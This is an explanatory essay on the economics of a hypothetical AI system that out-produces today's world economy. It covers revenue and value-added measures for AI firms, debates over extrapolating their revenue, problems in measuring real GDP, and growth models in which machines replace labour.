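# The economics of firms and investment if one AI system out-produced today's world economy

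## The thought experiment and the economics it needs

An economy-sized AI system is a hypothetical system that produces more in a year than the whole world does now. World GDP, the market value of all final goods and services produced in a year, is about $120 trillion in 2026. The thought experiment also assumes that a single firm owns the system. Economists have long modelled what happens to growth and wages when machines can do people's work, and this case is near the extreme of those models. It also raises questions that growth theory mostly leaves out, such as how much of the income the owner could keep and whether the people who financed the system would get their money back.

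"One system" could mean millions of copies of a model running in data centres on several continents, all controlled by one owner. The thought experiment leaves open whether people would keep producing alongside the system, and whether the owner would sell the output or use it to build more machines. It also leaves open whether "more output" means a larger quantity of things or a higher market value, which can differ enormously.

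### The basic terms

Gross domestic product, or GDP, counts final goods and services at market prices. A $5 loaf of bread adds $5 to GDP, and the flour in it adds nothing further because the price of the loaf already covers it. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. If a bakery sells $500,000 of bread a year and buys $200,000 of flour, electricity and paper bags, its value added is $300,000. The value added of all producers sums to GDP, apart from taxes and subsidies on products. Adding up their sales instead gives a much larger and fairly useless number, because it counts the flour once when the mill sells it and again in the price of the bread.

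Capital means the lasting things that people make to produce other things, like the bakery's ovens. Economists call capital a reproducible factor because an economy can turn some of its output into more ovens. An economy cannot manufacture bakers, but factory-made machines might be able to do their work too, which is much of the reason AI interests growth theorists. Compute, the chips and data centres on which AI systems train and run, is capital in this sense.

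A production function is a formula for how much output a given amount of inputs produces. It is usually written Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. For example, two ovens and four bakers might make 1,000 loaves a day. Doubling both gives 2,000, while doubling only the ovens might give 1,200, since four bakers can't properly tend four ovens.

The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers. If the bakery pays $180,000 in wages out of its $300,000 of value added, its labour share is 60% and its capital share 40%. When machines get cheaper, the change in that split depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another as their relative price changes. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of ovens and the bakery responds with 5% more ovens per baker, the elasticity is about 0.5 and the two inputs are gross complements.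 The labour share rises because relative wages have gone up by more than the bakery has reduced its use of bakers relative to ovens. If it responds with 20% more ovens per baker, the elasticity is about 2, the inputs are gross substitutes, and the labour share falls. The dividing line is an elasticity of one, and much of the later argument depends on whether the elasticity between AI and human labour is above or below it.

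Economists use "rent" to mean income beyond what is needed to bring an input into use. If the only bakery licensed to trade inside a railway station earns $50,000 a year more than it needs to stay open, that $50,000 is rent, whoever owns the building.

### Revenue, value added, market value and addressable market

Discussions of the size of AI firms tend to confuse these four quantities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, and its filings make it possible to distinguish them.

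Revenue is what customers pay a firm over some period. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $11.6 billion in the quarter before and only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Anthropic's value added is smaller than its revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter and spent $5.6 billion on compute. It rented most of that compute from other firms, so its value added was about $6 billion, before subtracting smaller purchases. At that rate, its value added is $24 billion a year, or 0.02% of world GDP, and an economy-sized system would have to be some 5,000 times as large. The figure also depends on whether the firm owns or rents its chips. Anthropic has begun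 to buy some of its own, and a firm that buys chips instead of renting them reports more value added even though the same machines do the same work.

A firm's market value is the total price of its shares at one moment, and it reflects what buyers expect the firm to earn over many years. Anthropic's shares sold at $83 in the public offering and opened at $111.50 on November 19, which briefly put the company's value above $2 trillion, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Comparing that $2 trillion with the world's yearly output of $120 trillion is misleading, because market value isn't an amount produced in a year. It is more useful to compare Anthropic's profit with the yearly profit that would justify the price. Fortune (2026) estimated this at $59 billion to $79 billion, using the usual ratios for large Nasdaq companies of 34 times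 past profit or 25 times expected profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

The total addressable market is the loosest of the four. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) defines it as the annual revenue a company could theoretically take with 100% of its market. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic would put its own above $30 trillion. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, took in a total of $2.4 trillion the year before. Anthropic's figure is so large because it covers all the work that AI models could complete, and so counts human labour, whereas an ordinary software company would count spending on software. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’ is worth* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the venture investor Alex Brunicki as saying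 that the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

If about half of world income goes to workers, the $30 trillion amounts to half of what the world's workers earn. It is not a forecast of sales. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the claim absurd because annual US GDP is only $32.5 trillion, but that comparison is a little unfair to a company that sells worldwide. The more serious problem is that the figure values the work at today's wages. If a model does a $100 job for $5, $100 of addressable market becomes $5 of revenue.

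A firm's income can be far smaller than the pool of work its products are used for. In a rough calculation in 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put work that people can do remotely at around a fifth of world GDP, or about $22 trillion, which is fairly close to Anthropic's figure. It supposed that the products of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made people 10% more productive at this work and that OpenAI collected a tenth of the gain. OpenAI's revenue would then be $220 billion, or 1% of the pool.

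### Larsen's extrapolation

Nobody has offered a sales forecast that reaches world GDP, but one argument from 2026 gets within sight of it. The AI forecaster Thomas Larsen used revenue to put a date on artificial general intelligence, or AGI. By this he meant, loosely, AI so useful that taking it away would slow AI research more than taking away the human researchers. The steps are short:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for three years and stood at about $10 billion at the end of 2025.
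2. If it keeps growing tenfold, it reaches $100 billion at the end of 2026, $1 trillion at the end of 2027 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028.
3. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will have revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
4. So AGI arrives between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

The upper limit in the third step rests on a guess about the rest of the industry. Larsen reasoned that if one company's revenue equals roughly a tenth of current world GDP, the AI industry's total probably equals half of world GDP or more, which is hard to see happening without AGI. That multiple looks high. Adding in the sales of chipmakers and cloud companies can produce it, but that counts the same dollars several times. Larsen had the most doubt about the second step and expected growth to slow at some point.

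These figures are annualized rates, which scale recent sales up to a full year. A company whose rate climbs smoothly from $1 trillion to $10 trillion during 2028 sells about $3.9 trillion of services that year. A rate of $10 trillion is a twelfth of world GDP, but it measures revenue, so the company's share of value added would be lower. On the same trend, the rate would pass $120 trillion early in 2030.

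Critics called the argument circular. They argued that revenue of $10 trillion would require extremely capable AI, so anyone who doubts that such AI is near should be equally doubtful that the revenue trend will continue. One critic drew an analogy to a puppy that has doubled in size in a few weeks. If it kept growing at that rate, it would outgrow every dog that has ever lived, which only a mutant could do, but that doesn't imply that the puppy is a mutant.

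Defenders replied that the argument is about speed and does not depend on the term AGI. If growth continues at its current rate, they said, one company's models will take over large parts of the economy within a few years. They also thought the puppy was a poor comparison, because every earlier puppy stopped growing at a known size, while there is no known size at which AI must stop, since it could in principle do any work that people are paid to do.

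The critics are right that revenue no one has earned yet is not evidence of anything, but revenue already earned can be strong evidence. Suppose, as a made-up example, that someone gives a 30% chance to a world in which AI soon does most work and 70% to one in which it stalls, and that revenue of $80 billion by late 2026 had a 50% chance in the first world and 10% in the second. Seeing that revenue should raise the 30% to 68%. But people disagree about those two likelihoods. Some critics thought that AI not much better than today's could earn $10 trillion if it had another decade to spread, in which case high revenue is weak evidence of capability. The defenders answered that 2028 leaves no time to rebuild whole industries around weaker tools, so revenue on that scale by then would need AI that can step straight into professionals' jobs.

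### The trend against the figures

Anthropic measures its current pace of revenue by its run rate, which is the last 28 days of usage fees times 13, plus monthly subscription fees times 12 (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). The company reported a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, and Ehsan calculates about $71 billion for the end of September. The earlier points below are press figures that Nolan collected.

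| Month's end | Tenfold-a-year trend | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $10 billion | about $9 billion |
| May 2026 | $26 billion | $47 billion |
| July 2026 | $38 billion | $65 billion |
| September 2026 | $56 billion | about $71 billion |
| October 2026 | $68 billion | about $81 billion |

After ten months, Anthropic was still ahead of Larsen's line, and two more months of growth like October's would take its run rate past $100 billion by the end of the year. But it gained most of that lead in the spring. Growing tenfold in a year means growing 21% a month, and the run rate grew only 25% in the three months to the end of October, or about 2.4-fold a year. If that pace held, the run rate would be near $550 billion at the end of 2028, about a twentieth of Larsen's $10 trillion. Sales for 2028 would be roughly $360 billion, still well above the forecast of $190 billion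 to $200 billion on which the share offering's valuation depended, according to a report carried by Euronext.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth also slowed in its audited-style accounts, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Growing tenfold in a year requires 78% growth each quarter. Price cuts and discounts alone reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Anthropic warns in the filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

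Physical limits on how fast a company can add compute are another reason to expect this. Revenue equals the amount of compute times the revenue per unit. If a company's compute only triples in a year, tenfold revenue growth requires each unit to earn 3.3 times as much. Anthropic managed a similar increase in early 2026. By Tully's figures, its sales per dollar of compute cost rose from just under 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If sales per unit of compute grew 3.3-fold in each of the next two years and compute cost the same per unit, Anthropic would have sales of about $23 for each dollar of compute, and competitors would have a strong incentive to undercut its prices.

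OpenAI's figures are weaker. Its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's own expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Revenue growing tenfold a year would have risen 47% in those two months. The stall was abrupt. Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing" and that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter.

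Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October alone, so OpenAI's flat period is better evidence that customers switch between laboratories than that demand for AI has dried up. Some of one laboratory's growth may come from taking its rivals' customers, which it can do only until it has them all.

History gives the sceptics some support, though less than it used to. In 2025, Epoch AI found no company that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion of yearly revenue in three years. The fastest American companies, Tesla and Meta, had taken seven years, and ByteDance, TikTok's parent, had taken five. Anthropic may well do it much faster. Yet Epoch AI found only a few firms that had more than doubled their revenue in a year from a base above $10 billion. At two of them, the drugmaker Gilead and the gas exporter Cheniere, revenue levelled off and fell within the next two years, while the chipmaker Nvidia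 more than doubled its revenue two years in a row.

### The questions in order

Suppose the growth does not stop, or that some other firm gets there later. The case then raises these questions, and the later ones lean on the answers to the earlier:

1. On what measure could one system out-produce the world, and does a larger quantity of output also mean a larger market value?
2. What does growth theory predict when machines can replace labour?
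3. Which tasks would stay hard to automate, in production and in research, and how far would they hold back everything else?
4. What would happen to wages, and who would buy the output?
5. Could a single firm contain that much economic activity?
6. What fraction of the value would the owner keep as profit?
7. When would investors get their money back with the return they require, given that a firm can ruin itself by buying compute too early?
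8. What would growth that fast do to interest rates and to the price of shares and land?
9. Would governments cap or tax the system, and would the firm's ownership of it hold at all?

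## What "more output than the world" could mean

An AI system's yearly output has no single size. There are at least four ways to put a dollar figure on it, and for the same work the figures can differ a hundredfold:

- The replacement value is what people would earn, at today's wages, for doing the same work.
- The AI sector's value added is its sales, at the prices that prevail once the system is running, less its purchases from other sectors.
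- The GDP gain is world real GDP with the system minus world real GDP without it.
- The user benefit is the most that people would pay for the system's services rather than go without them, whether or not they have to pay it.

A firm could truthfully say that it out-produces the world on one of these and come nowhere near it on another.

### Ten billion workers

Suppose the system does as much work in a year as 10 billion average people. If hiring each person would cost $20,000 a year, the replacement value of that work is $200 trillion, well above world GDP of about $120 trillion.

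The wage is roughly right. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118 trillion at market exchange rates. By the figures in the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*, a little under 53% of output goes to labour and the world has 3.6 billion workers, which makes about $17,000 each. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, world output is $210 trillion and the average is about $31,000. On either measure, 10 billion average workers would earn about one and a half times world output.

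If rival systems can do the same jobs, buyers will stop paying human wages for the system's work.

| Price of one worker's yearly output | Total sales | Sales as a share of today's world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $200 trillion | 167% |
| $12,000 | $120 trillion | 100% |
| $2,000 | $20 trillion | 17% |
| $200 | $2 trillion | 1.7% |

The system does the same work in every row. At any price below $12,000, which is only 40% less than the human wage, its sales are smaller than world GDP, even though it does nearly three times as much work as all the world's workers do now. Its value added is lower than its sales because the sector has to buy electricity and materials from outside. If those cost $50 per worker's output, value added at the $200 price is $1.5 trillion.

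Replacement value is also flawed, because the $20,000 is what employers pay when 3.6 billion people are at work. Nobody has observed the wage at which employers would hire 10 billion more, but it is surely lower. Anthropic's figure for its addressable market has the same flaw.

### More output from a shrinking sector

The AI sector's sales are price times quantity, so they fall whenever the price drops by a larger factor than the quantity rises. Suppose that early on the system does the work of 1 billion people at $10,000 each, for sales of $10 trillion, and that some years later it does the work of 10 billion at $200 each. Its work has grown tenfold, but its sales have fallen by four-fifths, to $2 trillion. Suppose also that this cheap work helps the rest of the economy double its output, from $120 trillion to $240 trillion. (The actual growth would depend on which tasks stay hard to automate.)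 The AI sector's share of total output then falls from about 8% to less than 1%.

Something like this has already happened with computer chips. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in the Bank of Canada working paper *Measuring the AI Economy*, point out that chip output grew enormously when adjusted for quality, while the industry's share of GDP stayed modest and fairly stable because each generation of chips offered the same performance at a much lower price. They compare the AI sector to a country that exports more and more of a good as its price collapses. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati showed in 1958 that such a country can even end up poorer by producing more, and called this "immiserizing growth".

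Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, described on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* how a product's share of spending usually changes as its price falls. A new good takes a tiny share because it is so expensive. As it gets cheaper, people buy so much more that its share rises. Eventually they have about as much as they want, and further price cuts shrink the share, as happened with food. If AI work follows the same course, a large AI share of GDP would be a sign that AI work is useful but still fairly scarce. Once AI work is abundant, its share could be small.

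### How statisticians build real GDP

Nominal GDP adds up spending at each year's prices, so it rises with inflation even if output doesn't. Real GDP is meant to remove the price changes. The obvious method is to value every year's quantities at the prices of one base year, as the US Commerce Department did until 1996. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, used this method to calculate US growth in 1998 and got 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices.

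Americans produced the same things in 1998 whichever prices Whelan used. But the goods whose output grows fastest, such as computers, tend to get cheaper. An old base year values them at their old, high prices, so their growth dominates the total.

Since 1996 the department has chained its figures. It compares each period only with the one before, and then multiplies the growth factors together. For each link it uses a formula that Irving Fisher popularized in 1922:

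growth factor = √(L × P)

Here L is this period's output divided by last period's, with both valued at last period's prices, and P is the same ratio at this period's prices.

Chaining works well when prices change by a few percent a year, but not when a price falls a hundredfold. In an imaginary economy, households buy 100 bus rides at $1 and 10 hours of AI tutoring at $1. A year later they buy 102 bus rides at $1 and 1,000 hours of tutoring at one cent. At the old prices, output has grown 902%, from $110 to $1,102. At the new prices, it has grown 12%, from $100.10 to $112. Fisher's formula gives 235%. If households spent a steady $10 a year on tutoring throughout, chaining the figures daily would instead give about 54%.

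Another drawback of chaining is that the parts no longer add up to the whole. In Whelan's example, US real GDP grew 3.8% a year from 1996 to 1998, but subtracting real computer output from it would have suggested that the rest of the economy grew only 2.1% a year, which was far too low. For the same reason, nobody could find one AI system's contribution to real GDP by subtracting its real output from the total.

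### Why Trammell says real GDP is not a quantity

Even when measured perfectly, chained real growth depends on the path an economy takes between two dates. On the podcast, Trammell asked listeners to imagine two histories of the United States from 1950 to 2025 that start and end identically, atom for atom. In one of them, the iPhone comes out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Chained real growth over the 75 years can differ between the two histories, and with a suitable choice of history it can be any number at all. This is why he says that real GDP "is not a quantity".

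This is because real growth at any moment is the average growth of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. The same growth in a good therefore adds more to the total when the good takes up a larger share of spending. The order of events is irrelevant only if everyone has the same tastes, those tastes never change, and people spend the same fraction of their income on each good however rich they are. The last condition, which economists call homothetic preferences, is plainly false, since a starving person spends nearly everything on food and a billionaire doesn't.

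Anson Ho, who was interviewing him, replied that physicists call work a quantity even though the work done between two states depends on the route. That is a fair point about the word "quantity", but the measure still depends on the route. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies of China and the United States* (2017) describes three countries with identical starting and final conditions, for which official methods would report real growth ranging from 2% to 3.5% a year. Over 40 years, an economy would slightly more than double at the lower rate and quadruple at the higher one.

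New goods make the problem worse. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on music, so real GDP growth falls towards 1%. Real GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented the quartet, even though people have just as much food, plus the music. If the quartets later disappear, real GDP falls further, although food output is the same as it would have been without them.

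Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, applies this to machines that can do everything. In the paper's example, an economy makes one good and grows 2% a year until an advance automates all production and makes a second good possible. People value each extra unit of the old good less than the last, but this isn't true of the new good. For 14 years productivity in both goods grows 30% a year, all the extra capacity goes into the new good, and real GDP grows 30% a year. After that, productivity in the old good grows 100% a year while productivity in the new one stops growing. By then the old good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, so real GDP grows just 1.5% a year, slower than before automation. Without the new good, real GDP would have grown 100% a year, though everyone would have been worse off.

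Jess Riedel, replying to that post, argued that the result comes from the assumed tastes and has little to do with automation or novelty. If spending shifts towards slow-growing goods, real growth slows, however capable the machines are. Riedel still expected real GDP to grow rapidly after AGI, because some people will want things that have no natural limit, such as planet-sized computers or expeditions to the Andromeda galaxy. Riedel seems right about the mechanism, so a forecast of real GDP in a fully automated world is partly a forecast of what people will want to buy, and nobody knows much about that.

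Valuing everything at 2026 prices doesn't solve the problem, because it can greatly overstate growth when a good becomes abundant. Riedel noted that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and that factories now make nearly a sextillion of them a year. At the 1949 price, that output would be worth about a trillion trillion dollars, or some eight billion times world GDP. Trammell makes the same point by imagining that someone turns the oceans into orange juice. Much less juice would be enough. At today's price of $2 a litre, a machine that made 60 cubic kilometres of it a year, less than Lake Geneva holds, would out-produce the world, even though almost all of the juice would go to waste. Prices from after the change can instead understate growth. The writer John Wentworth observed that they give most weight to whatever has not become cheap, so even a huge jump in AI would look smooth in the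 figures.

### AI GDP

Ordinary national accounts count most AI work as an input, like a bakery's flour, so Korinek and McKelvey propose calculating a separate "AI GDP", as if every data centre and AI laboratory stood on an island that traded with the human economy. The island exports AI services and imports electricity and human labour, and training new models counts as investment. For the United States in 2025, they estimate $164 billion of services plus $110 billion of training, minus $12 billion of electricity and $11 billion of labour, which comes to about $250 billion. That is roughly the revenue of the American airline industry and 0.2% of world GDP.

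They then adjust for quality. They estimate spending on compute from AI data centres' electricity use and chip rental prices, and get $37 billion for 2023, $90 billion for 2024 and $219 billion for 2025. They assume half the compute runs models for users and half goes to training and research.

The estimate for the half that serves users is based on the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests. Firms bill for AI text by the token, a word fragment, and the price per token fell about 97% a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer of given quality fell by only 94% a year, or 16-fold. Spending on this half grew about 2.4-fold a year and each dollar bought 16 times as much, so real output grew about 39-fold. The compute needed to train a model to a given performance fell more slowly, by about two-thirds a year. Across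 both halves, quality-adjusted AI output grew 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025, or more than 560-fold in two years.

AI GDP grew even faster by this method, because the island's imports of power and labour grew more slowly than its output. In 2023 dollars, it rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025, nearly as much as the GDP of the United States. At that pace it would reach about $860 trillion in 2026, seven times world GDP, while the American AI sector's nominal value added would still be well under 1% of world GDP.

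Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality improvement had passed straight into final goods, it would have added at most 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They do not suggest that Americans are hundreds of times better off as a result, and they say the link between test scores and usefulness is uncertain. If last year's model already answered someone's questions well, they gain little when the same answers cost a sixteenth as much. The estimates are therefore good evidence that the capacity to produce AI work is growing extremely fast, but they are only weak evidence of how much that work is worth.

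They expect this to change if AI becomes a close substitute for human labour. Buyers would then compare its price with a human wage instead of with the price of last year's model. Prices might fall more slowly or even rise, so growth in capacity would show up in ordinary GDP. This is possible, but a human wage only limits what buyers will pay for AI work, and sellers could still undercut one another.

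Statisticians also have trouble with the nominal figures. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (Epoch AI, August 2026) estimates that official figures miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, because the company designs its chips there and has other firms make them. The omission lowers measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and Epoch AI thinks the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Statisticians would probably have similar trouble determining where an AI system with data centres on several continents produces its output.

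### Investors and growth

For investors, the right starting measure is the AI sector's value added at actual prices, because their returns come in money, not replacement value. If the system in the example cost $10 trillion to build, sales at $20,000 per worker's output would equal that cost in less than three weeks. At $200, it would take five years, even before electricity costs.

For growth theory, the relevant figure is the gain in GDP, which can be smaller than the system's output. Suppose the system does the work of 10 billion people. If all 3.6 billion human workers stopped working when it took over, total work would rise 2.8-fold, from 3.6 billion people's worth to 10 billion. If they all kept working, it would rise 3.8-fold, to 13.6 billion.

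Chained real GDP is a usable measure of that gain over a few years in which prices don't change too sharply. Over longer periods, or across a change as large as full automation, counting physical things such as machines, energy and compute is safer. Trammell has still tried to forecast real growth. Assuming that machines eventually automate everything, his middle 50% range for the peak growth rate is ten times to a trillion times today's rate.

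### Benefit to users

People often get far more from a service than they pay for it. Suppose buyers would take 1 billion workers' worth of AI labour at $20,000 per worker, 4 billion at $2,000 and all 10 billion at $200. At $200, they pay $2 trillion in total. The first billion is worth at least $20 trillion to them, the next 3 billion at least $6 trillion and the last 6 billion at least $1.2 trillion, so the user benefit is at least $27 trillion. The replacement value is $200 trillion because it is calculated by valuing all 10 billion at $20,000 each, a price at which buyers would take only 1 billion.

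How much of the extra $25 trillion appears in real GDP depends on how the price came down. If it fell gradually from a level at which hardly anyone bought, frequent chaining would capture most of the gain. If the service suddenly appeared at $200, or free, the statistics would miss the gain. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have tried to fill this gap with GDP-B, a measure based on asking people how much money they would accept to give up a free product. Measured GDP could also fall if AI lets people do their own accounts and contracts, because accountants and lawyers would lose fees, just as a meal adds less to GDP when a family cooks it than when a restaurant does.

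Trammell thinks surveys of this kind could in principle deal with new and free goods, but not with path dependence, because no survey can give different people the same tastes. He prefers to measure how well off people are becoming by combining interest rates with what people will pay to reduce their risk of death.

### A new theory of value?

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues for a larger change. Once AI can do most cognitive work, Ruan expects production to separate from human labour, price from social value, the satisfaction of preferences from well-being, and output from human flourishing. Ruan proposes Flourishing Value Theory, which defines the value of a system or policy as what it adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The theory also takes account of who benefits and ecological limits. It holds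 that, past a certain point, no amount of extra consumption makes up for some losses, such as the loss of control over one's own life.

Much of the problem is older than AI, and standard economics already has an answer to it. The labour in a product would no longer be a guide to its worth, but most economists gave up the labour theory of value in the nineteenth century. Ruan also points out that an abundant digital good can be nearly free and immensely useful. Textbooks explain this with water, which is cheap because its price reflects the value of the last litre, not of the whole supply. Economists also have a theory of rent, which covers an owner who charges a great deal for something scarce and harmful. As Ruan accepts, energy, land and human attention would stay scarce after AGI, so supply and demand would still explain their prices.

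A much stronger argument is that an AI system can change what people want, whereas every measure of user benefit takes their wants as given and is based on what they would pay. A system that talks to people all day could score highly by creating a craving and then satisfying it. Advertisers have long done this, but they couldn't hold a separate conversation with each customer. If the system's owner profits from the craving, willingness to pay is poor evidence that users are better off.

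Ruan's theory is therefore best understood as an account of what is good for people rather than an explanation of prices. It has no equations, and it cannot be used to predict what a year of AI work will sell for or how fast output will rise. Ruan would keep price, profit and GDP as partial signals. The theory does help in assessing welfare, because what people are willing to pay depends on how much money they have as well as on what they want. If most people lost their wages to the system, they might be able to pay almost nothing for its services, however much they needed them.

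## How growth theory treats machines that replace labour

Standard growth models explain why output per person in rich countries has grown about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. If machines can do everything workers do, much the same models can give growth of 40% a year.

### Why more capital is not enough today

The American economist Robert Solow published the standard growth model in 1956. His model lets the ratio of capital to output adjust, whereas earlier theorists had treated that ratio, the saving rate and the growth of the workforce as unrelated constants. In his Nobel lecture (*Robert M. Solow*, Nobel Prize), he recalled that steady growth under that assumption would have been "a miraculous stroke of luck", because the three numbers had to match by chance.

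In his model, people save a fraction s of output and turn it into new capital, while a fraction d of the existing capital wears out each year:

yearly change in K = sY − dK

Suppose that output takes the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3). The elasticity of substitution is then exactly one, and capital always earns a third of income. Suppose also that labour stays at 1, people save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. When capital is 1, output is 1, so the economy adds 0.25 of new capital, loses 0.05 and ends the year with 20% more capital. When capital is 8, output is only 2. New capital is then 0.5 and wear is 0.4, so capital grows 1.25% a year and output about 0.4%. Growth stops when capital reaches about 11.2 and output about 2.24, because all saving then goes on replacing worn-out machines.

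Saving more only postpones the point at which growth stops. If people saved 50% of their income instead of 25%, output would end up 41% higher and then stop growing again. Saving adds machines but not workers, so each worker has more machines to look after and each new machine adds less output. Lasting growth in output per person therefore has to come from better technology, in particular technology that lets each worker do more.

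### Machines that do the whole job

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey what happens when this limit disappears. Their simplest case is

Y = AK + BL

Here B is the yearly output of one worker and A is the yearly output of one unit of capital. If a machine takes one unit of output to build, A is also the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Capital no longer has diminishing returns. A new machine doesn't need a person to run it, so the thousandth adds as much output as the first.

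Putting this into Solow's equation and dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital:

growth of K = sA − d + sBL/K

The last term is the saving out of what people produce, relative to the stock of machines. It shrinks towards zero as the machines multiply, so the growth of both capital and output tends to sA − d and stays there, even if technology never improves again. The labour share is BL/(AK + BL), which tends to zero for the same reason. People's own output, BL, is as large as before, but it becomes a tiny part of the total. (What happens to wages is less clear and depends on more than this formula.)

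All this requires sA to be larger than d. Otherwise the machines wear out faster than investment from their own output can replace them, and output settles at a fixed level. Ordinary capital falls well short of this condition. If the world's capital is worth about three years of output and earns a third of income, it returns about 11% a year. Saving a quarter of that would replace less than 3% of the capital each year, while about 5% wears out. So a machine that could do any job would still not bring rapid growth if it cost as much, relative to what it produces, as ordinary capital does now.

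### How fast the machines could multiply

Suppose A = 1, so a machine produces output worth its own cost in a year. If owners reinvest half of that output and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, growth is 0.5 × 1 − 0.1, or 40% a year. Compounded continuously, that is 49% over a year. At this rate, an AI sector producing $1.2 trillion a year would take ln(100)/0.4, or about 11.5 years, to reach $120 trillion at constant prices.

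The answer changes a great deal with A and s. The table gives the number of years output takes to grow a hundredfold, with a tenth of the machines still wearing out each year.

| Machine productivity (A) | Reinvest 25% | Reinvest 50% | Reinvest 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | never | 92 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 184 | 31 | 13 |
| 1 | 31 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 5.1 | 2.7 |

Halving both A and s increases the 11.5 years to 184. Nobody has built machines that could do all human work, so the value of A for them is unknown.

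More is known about saving. Sytsma (2025) notes in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a simulation study for the research organization RAND, that the world saves roughly a quarter of its output. A single sector can reinvest a far larger share of its output while it is small. With outside investors, it can invest more than its whole output, so s temporarily exceeds one. But a quarter of world output is only about $30 trillion a year. That is easily enough to double a sector with $1.2 trillion of machines in a year, but not one with $60 trillion. At that size, the sector would have to grow mostly out of its own output.

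Depreciation and construction time also slow growth a little. Sytsma assumes that computing hardware loses 15% of its value a year, which lowers growth from 40% to 35% a year and stretches the hundredfold rise to 13 years. The formula has new machines start work at once, but if a data centre or robot factory takes a year to build, growth drops to about 28% a year and the hundredfold rise takes 16.5 years.

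### When the machines also get better

If A rises as well, growth speeds up instead of settling at a constant rate. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the next. Suppose A starts at 1 and improves 10% a year, with the other numbers as before. Output grows 50% a year at first. After 6.5 years, it has grown a hundredfold and is growing 96% a year.

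Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, calls these two sources of growth "self-reproducing" and "self-improving" machines. In his account, people could multiply before the industrial age, and land was the bottleneck. In the industrial age, capital could multiply and labour became the bottleneck. With machines that can do any job, labour can multiply again, much faster than people ever did.

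Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about saving, people won't cut their saving fast enough as they get richer to end the acceleration. The returns on investing rise so steeply that people keep investing unless their willingness to wait for more consumption falls towards zero as they get richer. That is possible, since most people would struggle to want a million times as much of everything.

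A also doesn't have to improve by itself. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn from the data that production generates. If machine productivity is fixed, growth in the model is finite. If productivity rises as some power of output, growth is explosive, because more output generates more data, which improves the machines and raises output again. Even a small power is enough. At 0.1, a tenfold rise in output raises machine productivity by only 26%, yet the growth rate keeps rising and output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date.

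Infinite output is impossible. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a longer version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2020) treat results that predict it as describing only the period before something like land or energy runs short. How quickly machines could improve themselves depends a lot on whether they can automate research.

### Close substitutes are enough

The result does not depend on perfect substitution, which is an extreme assumption. Suppose capital and labour each initially earn half of income, and effective capital then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. With a constant elasticity of substitution, the outcome is as follows.

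| Elasticity of substitution | Output rises | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 99% |
| 1 | 10-fold | 50% |
| 2 | 30-fold | 9% |
| Perfect substitutes | 50-fold | 1% |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 0.5, adding machines could never raise output to much more than double its starting level, because the economy would always be short of people. If the elasticity is 2, people are still useful and machines make them more productive, but output can keep growing without more people.

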